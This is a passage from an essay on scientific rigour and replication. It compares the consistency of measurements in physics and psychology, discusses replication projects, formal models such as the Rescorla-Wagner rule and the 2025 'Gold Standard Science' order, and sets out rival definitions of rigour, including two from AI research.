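All these comparisons concern quantities that researchers had already defined well enough to measure many times. For example, four of the social science reviews covered the effects of open education, a less formal style of teaching, on reading, mathematics, attitudes to school and self-concept. Their ratios were 5.87, 2.73, 2.16 and 1.39 respectively. Each ratio is based on studies of a single outcome, so none includes the disagreement between outcomes, which matters for a claim like "open education works". The similar ratios in physics and social science therefore do not show that researchers can bound the uncertainty of a verbal claim.

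Long error bars can also hide real differences. If true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation τ, and every study has a standard error s, the expected ratio is

R = 1 + (τ/s)²

Suppose τ is 0.1 standard deviations. Studies with 50 people per group have a standard error of 0.2, so the expected ratio is 1.25. With 800 per group, the standard error is 0.05 and the expected ratio is 5. A field of small studies can therefore look more consistent than a field of large ones even when the effects vary by the same amount. Physicists usually have much smaller uncertainties relative to the quantities they measure, so the same ratio can reflect very different amounts of knowledge in physics and psychology.

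Selective publication can make studies agree on the wrong value. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, many teams test it with 50 people per group, and journals publish only statistically significant benefits. Every published effect will then be larger than 0.39, and the average published effect will be about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. Birge's ratio for the published effects will be only about 0.2, which means that they agree more closely than we would expect if their error bars were correct.

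Researchers' expectations can have a similar effect, which is why some physicists use blind analysis. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together, which suggests that shared expectations or methods bias them. He did not find this in medicine. Agreement was worst in the comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knew the expected answer. But the laboratories were measuring different kinds of things, so the worse agreement may have other causes.

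Early measurements of the electron's charge are a well-known case of results that shared an error. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value from experiments with charged oil drops that was 15 times as precise as earlier ones. Over the next decade, he and his current and former students published further results that agreed with it. Measurements with X-rays, which began in 1928, eventually gave a different value. By 1936 physicists had found that Millikan had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Bailey points out that the consistent results had shared a bias, which became apparent only when other groups used another method.

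### Positive results across fields

The share of papers that support their own hypothesis is an indirect sign of selection. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers that reported testing a hypothesis, drawn from 20 disciplines. He recorded whether each reported at least partial support for the first hypothesis it mentioned. Overall, 84% did, with the share ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After he adjusted for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology and psychiatry as in space science.

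Psychological studies typically have less statistical power than studies in physics, so one would expect the opposite. If "positive" means significant, and psychologists published everything, a rate of 91.5% would require average power of at least 91.5%, even if every hypothesis were true. Unpublished failures and flexible analysis could both explain the excess. But psychologists may also test hypotheses that are more likely to be true, or easier to confirm, as Meehl argued directional ones are. Fanelli could not separate these explanations. He also knew each paper's field when he classified it, although an assistant agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers.

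The ranking does not divide neatly into mathematical and verbal sciences. Physics and chemistry had a larger share of papers reporting positive results than general social science, but applied disciplines had high rates whether they were physical, biological or social. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines on features expected to reflect consensus, such as the number of authors, the length of the paper and how many references it shared with others. On most of these, biology fell between physics and social science, which suggests a gradual change instead of a sharp divide. But more consensus in a field does not mean its results are more accurate, as Millikan's results show.

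### Replication projects

A replication project can avoid much of this selection by choosing published claims, repeating the studies and reporting every result. The first large one in psychology was the Open Science Collaboration, which in 2015 reported replications of 100 studies from three journals. A significant effect was found in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

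An effect can lose its statistical significance without contradicting the original estimate, so Bailey also compared the two results in each pair directly. Of the 87 pairs for which he could calculate z, 31% differed by more than two standard uncertainties, well above the 16% to 18% he found in physics and medicine, and 2.3% differed by more than five. He concluded that selection with normally distributed errors could not explain the most extreme differences, but that selection with heavy-tailed errors could.

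This seems to conflict with the finding that psychology is about as consistent as particle physics. The explanation may be that the studies in a review have often passed through the same selection by journals, so they can share its bias and agree, whereas a replication that will be reported whatever its result does not share that bias.

Replications outside psychology have given similar results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. It was part of SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The replications were large enough that a typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

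Success depended heavily on how the team defined it. These are 5 of the 13 criteria they applied:

| Criterion | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| The original and replication data together show a significant effect | 74.8% |
| The replication result lies inside a prediction interval based on the original | 51% |
| The replication is significant and in the same direction | 49.3% |
| The replication result lies inside the original's confidence interval | 39% |
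| The original result lies inside the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% |

If the error bars were right, the true effects were the same and selection had played no part, a 95% prediction interval would contain about 95% of the replication results. The last criterion would be met less often, because the original estimate also contains sampling error. With the project's median sample sizes of 206 people in the original studies and 545 in the replications, the expected rate is roughly 70%. Both observed rates are far below these expected rates. The top figure overstates how well the original claims held up, because it counts the original evidence again.

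The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, and the replication effect was smaller in 80% of papers. Some of this shortfall comes from choosing only positive results, because significant estimates tend to be too high. Replication success rates, judged by significance and direction, ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology at 49.0%. The education figure came from only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between fields.

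López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations based on the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to decide whether the replication succeeded. When each original was combined with its replication using methods that correct for bias in the original, between 59.2% and 81.3% of pairs showed a significant effect. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, so many of these effects probably exist but are smaller than first reported.

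Effects can also shrink when experiments in laboratory biology are repeated. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compared 112 effects from cancer experiments with their replications. The average effect was 5.41 standard deviations in the original experiments and 1.19 in the replications, although a few very large original effects raised the first figure. Bailey's physics data contain no direct equivalent, since they cover quantities that physicists chose to measure repeatedly rather than a random sample of published claims.

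Some results are hard to reproduce even from the same data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% from the final data set, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The main difficulty was reconstructing how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables.

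A successful replication does not show that the original interpretation was right, either. Tyner and colleagues point out that both studies may use the same faulty measure. They also had to decide what counts as repeating a study. If a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour used Barack Obama as its example of a leader, a new team could use Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and a hypothesis stated in words may not specify this.

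## Whether mathematical theories would reduce the uncertainty

When a hypothesis in words leaves unclear what counts as repeating a study, one remedy is to make the theory more exact. Many psychologists now recommend formal models, which express a theory as equations, a computer program or logical rules. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, collects the arguments for them but disputes that they would solve the problem. To write an equation, theorists must state assumptions that a sentence can leave vague, such as whether two influences add or multiply. Other researchers can then work out what the theory implies, and simulate it to see whether it produces the behaviour it should explain. The model may also predict a number, which few rival theories would match by chance.

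### A numerical prediction about guessing

In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, Gigerenzer (2024) describes a finding by a colleague in his research group. When German students judged which of two cities was larger, they did better with American cities than with German ones. Many had heard of Detroit but not Milwaukee, and guessed correctly that Detroit was larger. They had heard of both Bielefeld and Hanover, so they could not use recognition to choose between them.

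Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, and people who have heard of both cities are right 60% of the time. People who have heard of neither guess at random. For someone who recognises a proportion x of a large set of cities, the expected share of correct answers is

2x(1 − x) × 0.8 + x² × 0.6 + (1 − x)² × 0.5

This is about 68% for someone who recognises half the cities and 60% for someone who recognises them all. The theory therefore predicts that the less knowledgeable person will do better by eight percentage points, and a gap of 20 points would count against it as much as no gap. The equation also shows that researchers need to measure x and the two accuracy rates. It assumes that people always use the shortcut and that the accuracy rates don't change as people recognise more cities.

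Gigerenzer also cites a study of the Wimbledon tennis championships. Amateur players who recognised only half the competitors' names predicted the winners of 127 matches at least as well as the official rankings did. This result shows that recognition can be a good guide, but the study does not test a predicted gap of a particular size.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* describes Rescorla and Wagner's equation as the most influential theory of associative learning to come out of 25 years of research on animals. *How common is a common error term?* gives it in this form:

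ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a signal and a reward or shock, and ΔV is its change on one trial. λ is the greatest strength that the reward or shock can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. The prediction error is λ − ΣV. α and β are the learning rates for the signal and for the reward or shock, respectively.

Suppose α × β is 0.2 and λ is 1. A new signal followed by a reward rises to 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and gradually approaches 1. If an experimenter trains two signals separately until each reaches 1, and then presents them together with the usual reward, the animal expects twice the reward it gets:

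| Joint trial | Expected reward (ΣV) | Prediction error | Strength of each signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.36 | −0.36 | 0.61 |

The rule predicts that both strengths fall towards 0.5 with more joint trials. Rodents did respond more weakly to each signal, but *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* points out that the response later recovers without further training, as Rescorla found in rats. The rule has no way to restore lost strength, so it may have correctly predicted the weaker responses even though no strength was lost.

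Another prediction, that a safety signal would lose its effect if repeatedly presented alone without a shock, failed outright. Suppose a light alone always comes before a shock, but a light and a tone together never do. The light's strength approaches 1 and the tone's approaches −1, so they cancel out and the tone becomes a safety signal. If the experimenter then plays the tone alone, with no shock, λ is 0 and ΣV is −1. The prediction error is +1, and the tone's strength rises from −1 to −0.8. After ten such trials it would be about −0.11, so the tone should hardly reduce fear.

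Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla tested the model's prediction that a tone signalling safety would lose its strength when played alone. They found that the tone still worked as well as a safety signal they had not played alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) repairs the model with one change. It replaces any negative expectation with zero, because an animal cannot receive less than no shock. The prediction error is then zero, so the tone keeps its strength. The equation made this fault easy to find, whereas the sentence "animals learn when events surprise them" would not have produced the failed prediction.

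### Free parameters

Other failures require larger changes to the rule. Animals learn more slowly about a signal they have often encountered without consequences. The original rule doesn't predict this, because it predicts no change unless something surprising happens. Paskewitz and colleagues account for the slowing by reducing the learning rate each time the animal encounters the signal. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) derives it from a model in which animals track how uncertain they are about each association and learn less as they become more certain.

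Paskewitz and colleagues' basic model has one adjustable number, and their most elaborate version has five. They chose the values by hand and tried to reproduce only which group of animals showed more fear. They also assumed that fear rises with the expected shock, without specifying how steeply, so a fall in strength from 1 to 0.61 does not predict a 39% fall in fear. A theory written as equations can therefore still yield only a directional hypothesis. The model makes one new directional prediction, that extinguished fear will return less over time if the test is in unfamiliar surroundings.

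Gigerenzer criticises what he calls the "free-parameter game", in which psychologists re-estimate a model's parameters for every data set. Suppose an experimenter could measure V directly, and a signal's V reached 0.67 after five trials. This implies a learning rate of 0.2, so once the signals were fully trained, the V of each should fall to 0.61 in three joint trials. If it fell only to 0.90, the prediction would have failed. But an experimenter who re-estimated the rate from the joint trials could choose 0.036 and fit the result exactly. At that rate, the signal's V would have reached only 0.17 in the first five trials, not the measured 0.67.

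Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review of about 50 years of research on utility functions, which describe how much people value different amounts of money. The reviewers found that these functions predicted new data poorly or not at all, with no convincing advantage over naive alternatives. He points out that physicists treat the speed of light as a constant and don't adjust it to fit each experiment. Physicists do fit many parameters, as in the Fermilab muon curve, but they use separate data to limit many of them. The muon's magnetic moment must also be the same in every experiment, so an adjustment that fits only one experiment reveals a problem.

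Even a good fit may not identify the right model. Vanhasbroeck, Yu and Ariens support formal models in *No need to be indirect*, but show that four different models can predict the same average delay when a question becomes harder. Everyone might slow down by a similar amount, fewer people might guess quickly, people might need longer to gather enough evidence, or their attention might lapse more often. The four models predict different distributions of response times, so researchers can tell them apart only by looking beyond the average. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues therefore recommend testing models against both well-established patterns and the full data.

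### One account, many equations

Before researchers can fit a model, someone has to translate the theory into equations. *Transformed in Translation* (Panossian, September 2026) examined how much the result depends on the translator. It analysed 320 programs from an earlier experiment with two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, in which each model had translated each of five short accounts of mental processes 32 times. One account described how people make decisions when evidence passes a threshold. Half the translations started from a narrative and half from a list of causal statements.

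All the programs used the same restricted mathematical language. Each had 11 equations, with up to six terms per equation, built from a fixed list of 40 variables. Panossian trained classifiers on some of the programs and tested them on the rest. The classifiers saw only the mathematics, but they identified the original account 78.8% of the time (20% by chance) and the language model that had translated it 96.3% of the time (50% by chance). They could identify the language model 94.7% of the time from just the number of terms and similar measures of size.

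The equations therefore reflected both the theory and which language model translated it. On average, differences between the accounts explained 7.6% of the variation in how the equations behaved, and differences between the two language models explained 6.9%. Another 4.4% was associated with the translation batch, and 81.2% remained unexplained.

A theory might claim that feedback makes a mental state persist. To test this with one of the programs, a researcher also needs an update rule, which determines how each response changes the next state. Panossian ran all the programs for 600 steps under 33 versions of such a rule, varying features such as feedback strength, delays and limits on the state. In one version without limits, increasing the step size from 0.25 to 1 raised the share of runs that went out of bounds from 56.2% to 90.7%.

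Panossian then ranked the programs under each version and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 for the size of the final state, but only 0.05 for how reliably the state settled. The second figure comes from the 253 of 528 pairs of versions for which the correlation could be calculated. Anyone using these programs to learn which account produces the most stable state could get almost unrelated answers under different update rules.

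The experiment created part of this problem, because its mathematical language did not allow the translators to include an update rule. Panossian did not check whether the translations were faithful, so some of the variation may come from mistakes. The language was also so narrow that it could not exactly represent any of 68 published psychological models. The results therefore do not show how much expert theorists would disagree about a real theory. A similar method could measure that disagreement if experts first rejected the unfaithful translations. The spread among the remaining predictions could then be included in an error budget, like the spread among defensible analyses of the same data.

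### What equations leave open

Oude Maatman argues that formal models would leave psychological theories underdetermined by data, meaning that the results would not settle which theory to believe. Several theories can predict the same result, and researchers can blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis. He accepts that a point prediction leaves fewer rival theories. But it is useful only with a precise and valid measure, which an equation does not provide. For example, stress could mean a state of the body or a feeling. The hormone cortisol measures the first fairly directly but the second indirectly at best. A theorist can write an equation with a variable called "stress" without specifying which one they mean.

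The dispute over blocking illustrates his point. If a light already fully predicts a reward and a tone is then added, Rescorla and Wagner's equation gives a prediction error of zero, so the animal should learn nothing about the tone. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* counts this prediction of blocking among the model's successes. But *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports that Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking in 15 experiments. Soto replied that many of these experiments had used similar signals, for which three newer models predict weak blocking or none. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, also questioned how noticeable the signals were, the repeated tests and the reliance on a single control procedure.

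The original equation did not prevent this argument about auxiliary hypotheses. Still, Soto's explanation is easier to check than a vague appeal to different conditions, because experimenters can make the signals less similar and see whether blocking appears.

Oude Maatman also argues that verbal theories can make risky predictions, and cites the double helix structure of DNA. This example is doubtful, since the discoverers of the structure relied on measured distances and angles. He is more convincing when he says that theorists could think carefully about their assumptions without writing equations. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues agree that a vague theory usually produces a vague model, but think that formalisation forces researchers to examine their assumptions. The failed prediction about safety signals supports them, because a theorist working only in words could easily overlook the arithmetic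 that leads to it.

A deeper objection is that psychological attributes may not be quantities. The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised his colleagues for assuming that they are. Suppose one group's score on a memory test rises from 10 to 20, and another's from 30 to 42. The second group gained more points, but the first doubled its score, so it improved more on a logarithmic scale. If the scores show only who remembers more, both scales are equally good, and we can't tell from the data which group's memory improved more.

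*When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* extends this criticism to effect sizes. It argues that they do not really exist apart from the research design that produced them, and so have no bearing on whether a theory is close to the truth. That goes too far for a count, such as the number of words recalled in the flavanol trial. But the objection does apply when researchers treat the count as a scale of memory, as they would have to in an equation with memory as a variable.

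### Building, checking and replacing models

The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Meehl that rejecting a null hypothesis of no effect teaches researchers little, but he does not want social scientists to imitate physics. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, posted in January 2026, he calls even the strongest models in social science gross oversimplifications. One of his examples is prospect theory, a mathematical account of how people choose between risky options. He considers such models useful guides to thinking, but does not expect them to fit reality.

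Gelman recommends building the best model available, collecting data until its faults become clear, and then improving or replacing it. He compares a model to a car that its owner repairs until buying another is less trouble. Researchers can look for faults by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. For example, if a model of word recall often produced negative numbers of words, they would know that it needed a different distribution.

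One reader asked why psychologists should not test strong models, since scientists in every field use models they expect to be imperfect. Gelman answered that physics-like models do not work in psychology because too much is going on in a person's head. Another reader listed exceptions, including research on perception, memory and rapid decisions. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting in 1885 with himself as the only participant, and psychologists still reproduce his results. He learned nonsense syllables, which reduced the influence of what he already knew.

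The same reader admitted that these theories have a narrow scope. Psychologists can predict fairly well whether someone will recognise a patch of colour from earlier in an experiment, but not whether a stranger's face on a bus will remind them of a childhood holiday. Another commenter questioned whether the decision models predict anything. Researchers can estimate the rate at which different groups of people gather evidence, but the commenter asked what they could predict about a new experiment from that rate. The first reader replied that they would also need a theory of how the rate depends on the strength of the stimulus.

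In another exchange, one reader proposed modelling test scores in a school district by simulating many individual pupils as they learned English, changed schools or moved away. A second reader thought this would be excellent but expensive research, and doubted that the results would apply to other districts.

The disagreement with Gelman is partly about what to expect from a model. Psychologists have treated the Rescorla-Wagner rule much as he recommends, by finding where it fails and adding or replacing parts. Researchers can use his approach to find particular ways a model is wrong, but not to put a limit on the faults that nobody has found. The same is true of physicists' searches for hidden biases.

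### Theory or subject matter

Gelman's answer suggests that the difficulty lies in what psychologists study. *Physics Envy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, develops this argument across the sciences. Astronomers can describe a planet's orbit with a few numbers, but they explain its surface mainly with a narrative whose details differ from planet to planet. Finches vary even on a single island, unlike electrons, which all have the same properties. Social scientists also work with categories that have unclear boundaries. Official unemployment figures, for instance, leave out people who want a job but have given up looking for one.

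The essay also describes precise sciences that rely less on equations. Organic chemists and molecular biologists use many diagrams and verbal descriptions, yet they can predict reactions and explain in detail how cells make proteins. Mathematics is therefore not always necessary for precision, and machine learning shows that it isn't sufficient either.

Physicists also have more freedom to choose questions they can answer. *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Orona Avakian) describes a physicist who gives up predicting individual gas molecules and studies pressure and temperature instead. It contrasts this physicist with an education researcher whom policymakers ask whether a programme will raise pupils' earnings. The researcher cannot switch to an easier question, because the policymakers need an answer to that one.

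They argue that this matters because people judge a field by its greatest successes. Suppose the difficulty of each question is a random number between 0 and 1, with the same distribution in every field. Among n questions, the easiest has an average difficulty of

1/(n + 1)

A field that can try 99 questions will find one with a difficulty of about 0.01, while the easiest question in a field restricted to nine will have a difficulty of about 0.10. The first field will look more successful even though its questions are no easier on average.

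Common sense may also have answered the easiest questions about people. Anyone can predict that a roomful of quiet philosophers will look up if somebody screams and smashes a glass, so nobody counts that prediction as a scientific achievement. In the example with nine questions, removing the easiest would raise the lowest difficulty from 0.10 to 0.20 on average. Herrmann and colleagues think there is about an even chance that these two explanations account for more than 1% of the differences between fields, and a 1% chance that they account for more than half.

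Gigerenzer puts more of the blame on researchers' habits. He has heard psychologists defend testing only whether an effect differs from zero by saying that their science is too young for precise predictions. He replies that the field is more than a century old, and that the habit keeps it immature by letting researchers publish without specifying what their theories predict. He does not expect universal laws, but recommends precise theories of limited scope, like the one about recognising cities.

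He also points out that psychology and physics have long borrowed from each other. Gustav Fechner, a physicist, founded the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, a field in which researchers still test rival equations. Physics also borrowed from the study of society. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that errors in observing a star's position followed a normal distribution. The astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that crimes, suicides and marriages were unpredictable for individuals but stable in large groups, and he applied the same distribution to society. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann read his work and reasoned that gas molecules might behave in the same way, which led them to statistical mechanics.

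The same mathematics worked much better for gases than for societies, which is evidence that subject matter makes a difference. Molecules of a given gas are alike and follow the same laws everywhere, while rates of crime and marriage change with laws and customs. But theory makes a difference too. Rescorla's rats were no simpler than those in earlier experiments, and it took an equation to suggest that a reward could weaken what they had learned.

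## Whether rigour can be defined

Psychologists who want theories written as equations often hope to make their field more rigorous. "Rigorous" has its clearest meaning in mathematics, where a proof is rigorous if every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by stated rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, and rewrites 2a + 2b as 2(a + b). Anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has to accept the result, and a computer program can check each step.

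Mathematicians usually leave out steps they consider obvious, and sometimes they are wrong to do so. Euclid's first proof constructs an equilateral triangle from two overlapping circles, but his axioms don't guarantee that the circles meet. Later mathematicians could say exactly what was missing and add an axiom to supply it.

Scientists can't prove their conclusions in this way, because no rule of logic leads from a finite number of observations to a claim about unobserved cases. Even a valid proof doesn't show that its axioms are true of the world. A definition of rigour for an empirical field therefore has to give people something else to check. The main candidates are the researchers' practices, the chance that their test would have exposed a false claim, and how well their methods serve the aims of the field.

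### Lists of good practice

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and expects applicants to show that their work is rigorous. NIH's *Enhancing Reproducibility through Rigor and Transparency* defines rigour as "the strict application of the scientific method" to ensure unbiased, well-controlled research. This definition depends on what "the scientific method" means, which philosophers still disagree about. It also depends on research being "unbiased", which nobody can confirm just by inspecting a study's procedures. NIH's *Guidance* is more specific and requires applicants to describe weaknesses in the earlier research that supports their project and explain how they will address them.

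In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), with a longer list of nine criteria that US government agencies must apply to their scientific work. A month later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) explained the criteria in guidance to the agencies. The table summarises what OSTP (2025) wants agencies to encourage.

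| Criterion | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Testing a hypothesis by several methods, with consistent results |
| Transparent | Sharing methods, data and analytical tools |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Reporting confidence intervals or similar measures, and the limits of the findings |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Combining expertise from different fields |
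| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Replicating studies; having teams with rival hypotheses design tests together |
| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Stating measurable criteria for rejecting a hypothesis; preregistration |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Using independent experts and clear criteria |
| Accepting of negative results | Publishing studies that find no effect |
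| Without conflicts of interest | Disclosing interests; independent oversight |

Most of these practices help researchers avoid or find mistakes, but following them doesn't guarantee a sound result. The OPERA team followed several of them, but a loose fibre-optic cable still made its neutrinos seem faster than light. Not every practice is necessary either, since Ebbinghaus worked alone and his findings on forgetting have held up.

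Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), members of a National Academies council on research integrity writing as individuals, raise a related problem in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*. They point out that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not each meet all nine criteria, although together they do. Similarly, no single trial was enough to show that the drug tamoxifen reduces deaths from breast cancer, but the combined trials were. They recommend applying the criteria mainly to findings supported by several kinds of study. They also warn that the list favours research that tests hypotheses, although science also needs research that generates them.

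Even the first criterion, "reproducible", is open to interpretation. OSTP uses the word for a finding that holds up under different methods, and "replicable" for one that recurs when researchers repeat the same study. A 2019 National Academies report used "reproducible" for getting the same result from the same data and code. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* replaces "reproducible" with "replicable" in its list of the nine criteria.

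### The dispute over the order

Critics objected mostly to how the government would enforce the criteria. Under the order, each agency head chooses a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the senior civil service to oversee the handling of alleged violations. The appointee's office can correct scientific information and refer employees for possible discipline. The appointee may, but need not, consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process.

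In *Fool's gold* (2025), David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued that this allows political appointees to override the conclusions of government scientists. Nature (2025) reported that nearly 4,900 people had signed an open letter against the order, and Sengupta (2025), in *The White House Gutted Science Funding. Now It Wants to ‘Correct’ Research*, gave the number as more than 6,000. *Trump's new gold standard rule will destroy American science*, a ZNetwork opinion article by scientists, some of them from the open science movement, accused the administration of imitating the movement's language.

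The administration's case begins with examples of what it considers misuse of science. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a worst-case projection for right whales that the agency itself thought was very likely wrong, and an appeals court overturned its decision. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) describes how OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, defended the order as a way to reinforce established principles. He argued that people appointed to represent the public should help direct taxpayer-funded research, but did not directly answer the criticism of the enforcement process.

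Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the journal Science, thought it reasonable to fear that the administration would misuse the order. He also said scientists had made the order possible by being slow and defensive when critics found mistakes. Days later he accused the administration of breaking its own rules by citing fake studies in a report on vaccines.

The argument over enforcement matters for the definition because someone has to interpret the criteria. Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can check it line by line. But the order also tells agencies to avoid "overly precautionary" assumptions in most decisions, and an appointee and a scientist could disagree about which assumptions those are without either breaking a rule. Criteria that depend so much on judgement give considerable power to whoever applies them.

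### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges research by how well it guards against error. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false.

Suppose researchers measure an effect d with a standard error s, and claim that the true effect is greater than c. To find the severity of the test, they calculate how likely they would have been to get a result below d if the true effect were only c:

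severity = Φ((d − c)/s)

As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the invented study of video games and noise, d was 0.20 standard deviations and s was 0.05. Four times as many participants would reduce s to 0.025. If the measured effect stayed the same, the severity for different claims would be:

| Claim about the true effect | Original study | Four times as many participants |
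|---|---|---|
| Greater than 0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Greater than 0.10 | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Greater than 0.15 | 84% | 97.7% |
| Greater than 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| Greater than 0.25 | 16% | 2.3% |

The study is therefore a severe test of the claim that the effect exceeds 0.10, but a poor test of the claim that it exceeds 0.20. Measuring severity in this way addresses part of Meehl's complaint about large studies. With 50,000 people per group, an effect of 0.013 is statistically significant, but the claim that the true effect exceeds 0.02 has a severity of only about 13%. It does not address the rest of his complaint, because a severe test of an effect is not necessarily a severe test of the theory that predicted it.

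Severity also depends on how researchers found the claim. If they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and report whichever are significant, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one when no effect exists, compared with 5% if they test a single outcome. Mayo's talk *Your data-driven claims must still be probed severely* concerned such claims. In a comment on it, one reader criticised machine learning researchers for trying many hyperparameter settings and keeping the best. The reader said that a severe test would require them to show that they had expected a change to affect the result in a specific way.

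The philosopher Colin Howson objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A positive result seems to be good evidence of disease, because a healthy person would test negative 95% of the time. But 1,000 people will produce about 50 false positives and one true positive, so only about 2% of those who test positive are ill. Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and that the frequency of a disease in a population is not evidence about one patient. However, a doctor deciding on treatment still needs to know the 2% figure, so severity is more convincing as a measure of how demanding a test was than as a guide to what to believe.

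### The aims of a field

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, defines rigour by what a field is trying to achieve. Mathematicians pursue their aims through proof and natural scientists through demanding experiments, so he does not expect one standard to suit both. For AI he distinguishes three kinds:

- **Conceptual rigour** is clarity about basic terms, such as "intelligence".
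- **Epistemic rigour** is what turns findings into scientific knowledge. It requires results that researchers can reproduce, predict and explain.
- **Operational rigour** is what makes a system work reliably in practice, and relies on benchmarks, testing and monitoring.

A field can have one kind of rigour without the others. Engineers could trace every step of early rule-based AI programs, but the programs did badly outside narrow settings. Neural networks are far more capable, though researchers understand much less about why they work. Nguyen thinks operational rigour has replaced understanding in modern AI. He doubts operational rigour will be enough to keep powerful systems from causing serious harm, because developers would have to anticipate failures their tests do not cover.

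In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) criticise AI researchers for usually equating rigour with the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods. They add five other parts of rigour: the background knowledge behind a project, the values that shape it, the definition of its concepts, the reporting of its findings and the conclusions drawn from them. For each part, they ask whether researchers have made appropriate choices and stated them clearly.

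One of their examples is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Even with correct statistics, such a study is unsound if its basic assumption, that appearance reveals character, is unfounded. Another is an AI system that scores well on a mathematics benchmark. Its developers might conclude that it can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, or that it reasons like a human expert, and the second conclusion needs much more support than the first.

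The two frameworks use some of the same terms differently. Olteanu and colleagues' "epistemic rigour" concerns the knowledge a project starts from, whereas Nguyen's concerns the knowledge it produces. The choice of aims is a greater difficulty. An astrologer who wants satisfied clients might use disciplined methods that achieve this aim. Anyone who denies that this is rigorous would have to argue that the aim is wrong or that the astrologer's assumptions are baseless. Olteanu and colleagues' framework allows for both objections, but they offer it as an aid to debate, without rigid criteria for settling disagreements.

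### Three verdicts on one trial

The multivitamin part of the COSMOS-Web trial shows how these definitions can conflict. The informal claim in the NIH headline was that a multivitamin "improves memory in older adults".

This randomised, placebo-controlled trial does well when judged by a list of good practices. The only obvious doubt is about conflicts of interest, because companies that sell cocoa products and multivitamins supported the wider COSMOS trial. This support breaks the last of the nine criteria unless disclosure is enough.

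By Mayo's standard, the answer depends on the exact claim. Since chance alone would produce so large a difference only 2.5% of the time, the severity for the claim that the multivitamin raised average immediate recall is about 99%. For the claim that it raised recall by more than half the measured amount, the severity is about 87%. Nobody can calculate a severity for the claim that it "improves memory". For example, if the pills had only made participants more attentive, participants could still have typed more words straight after seeing them. The lack of improvement in delayed recall makes such explanations harder to dismiss.

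Nguyen, and Olteanu and colleagues, wrote about AI, but their questions apply here too. For a psychologist who wants to understand memory, the trial has a conceptual weakness, because immediate and delayed recall gave different results. A doctor advising patients would care less about the mechanism than about whether the gain, a fraction of a word on a list of 20, affects daily life. The experiment could be excellent and the headline still a poor interpretation of it. Much of the disagreement disappears once people say whether they are judging the trial, the claim about word counts or the claim about memory.

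### Rigour without a mathematical hypothesis

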